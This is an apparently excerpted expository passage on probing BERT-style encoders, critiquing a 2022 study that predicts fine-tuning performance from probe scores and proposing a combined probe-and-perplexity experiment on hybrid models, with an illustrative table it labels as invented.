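Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layers of BERT matter for fine-tuning, but it may still indicate which of several models will do well. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested this with 25 encoders. Five were standard models, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the other 20 were versions of four of these, deliberately damaged by training on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps.

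They probed all 12 layers of each model for seven properties, which gave 84 accuracy scores per model. For each of six GLUE tasks, they searched for the three scores that best predicted accuracy after fine-tuning:

predicted accuracy = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + θ₃s₃

where s₁ to s₃ are the probe scores and the θ values are fitted. Compared with a prediction from three random numbers, the typical error was 42% smaller for RTE, 73% smaller for SST-2, 76% smaller for CoLA and 81% smaller for QNLI.

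These figures are probably too optimistic. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores out of 84, and with only 25 models some combinations will fit well by chance. Zhu and colleagues used cross-validation, but they also chose the combination with the lowest cross-validated error, and they describe no similar search for the random numbers. The damaged models also make prediction easier, since training on scrambled text can lower both probe accuracy and fine-tuning performance. A test on new, undamaged encoders would be more convincing.

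Even if the predictions hold up, they do not show where anything is located inside a model. The most predictive layers were often not those with the highest probe accuracy. For instance, layer 1 scores for syntax tree depth helped to predict performance on all six tasks, although BERT's probe accuracy for that property peaks around layer 6. A low-layer score may simply reflect an encoder's general quality. The practical appeal of probing is that it takes less computing time. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 hours on a CPU.

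### Probing the hybrid models

The two methods would complement each other better if researchers probed the hybrid models themselves. Laubrock probed the original models and scored the hybrids by their answers. For an encoder, a combined experiment could work like this:

1. Choose sentences with labels for a property such as word order, and use the intact ones to measure perplexity as well.
2. Train a probe on the last hidden states of the pre-trained encoder and keep it fixed.
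3. Restore the fine-tuned encoder's layers from the top down. At every step, measure perplexity and the fixed probe's accuracy, then train a new probe on the hybrid's last hidden states.
4. Repeat the experiment from the bottom up.

The fixed probe resembles the old MLM head, because it fails if the information has moved to other directions. The new probe can follow such a move. Invented results for a model fine-tuned on SST-2 show how the measurements would work together:

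| Layers restored from the top | Perplexity | Fixed probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60% | 79% |
| 3 | 12 | 84% | 85% |
| 12 | 10 | 86% | 86% |

Before any restoration, the fixed probe is 26 points below its original score but the new probe is only 7 points below, so most of the fixed probe's loss comes from a change in how the states encode word order. After three restorations, the new probe is back to 85%. As with a drop in perplexity, this means the states leaving layer 9 must still contain the information about word order. Such a result would help settle whether fine-tuning on SST-2 erases word order or only makes it harder to read.

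If perplexity fell to 12 but the new probe stayed at 79%, the conclusion would instead be that fine-tuning's changes below layer 10 had made word order less accessible to the restored pre-trained layers, without much effect on masked-word prediction. Neither perplexity nor probes on the two original models could establish this alone.

Researchers could also probe the other layers of each hybrid. The layers below the join produce exactly the same states as in the fine-tuned model, so only the restored layers need new probes. For a 12-layer encoder, this leaves 90 distinct layer states to probe for each property in the top-down series, instead of 156.

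The probes and the perplexity test should use the same text with the same words masked. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe on BERT's last layer identified parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy when the words were visible and 84.4% when they were masked. Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the words were masked, and at layer 11 when they were visible.

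Their method could also show whether a hybrid uses the property. One would remove the property at the join between fine-tuned and pre-trained layers, then measure perplexity and probe the layers above. The probes matter because later layers can rebuild some of what the projection removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. When they removed it from a higher layer, the gap was 17 to 46 points.

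A combined design would still have the weaknesses of hybrid models. If pre-trained layers 10 to 12 cannot process the fine-tuned states below them, this mismatch may lower the probe's accuracy even though the information is still there. The bottom-up series helps detect the mismatch and follows Zhou's advice to test late layers on both upstream states. Another warning sign is a hybrid that scores below both original models on the probe or the perplexity test. Researchers should report such hybrids separately instead of averaging them into the curve.
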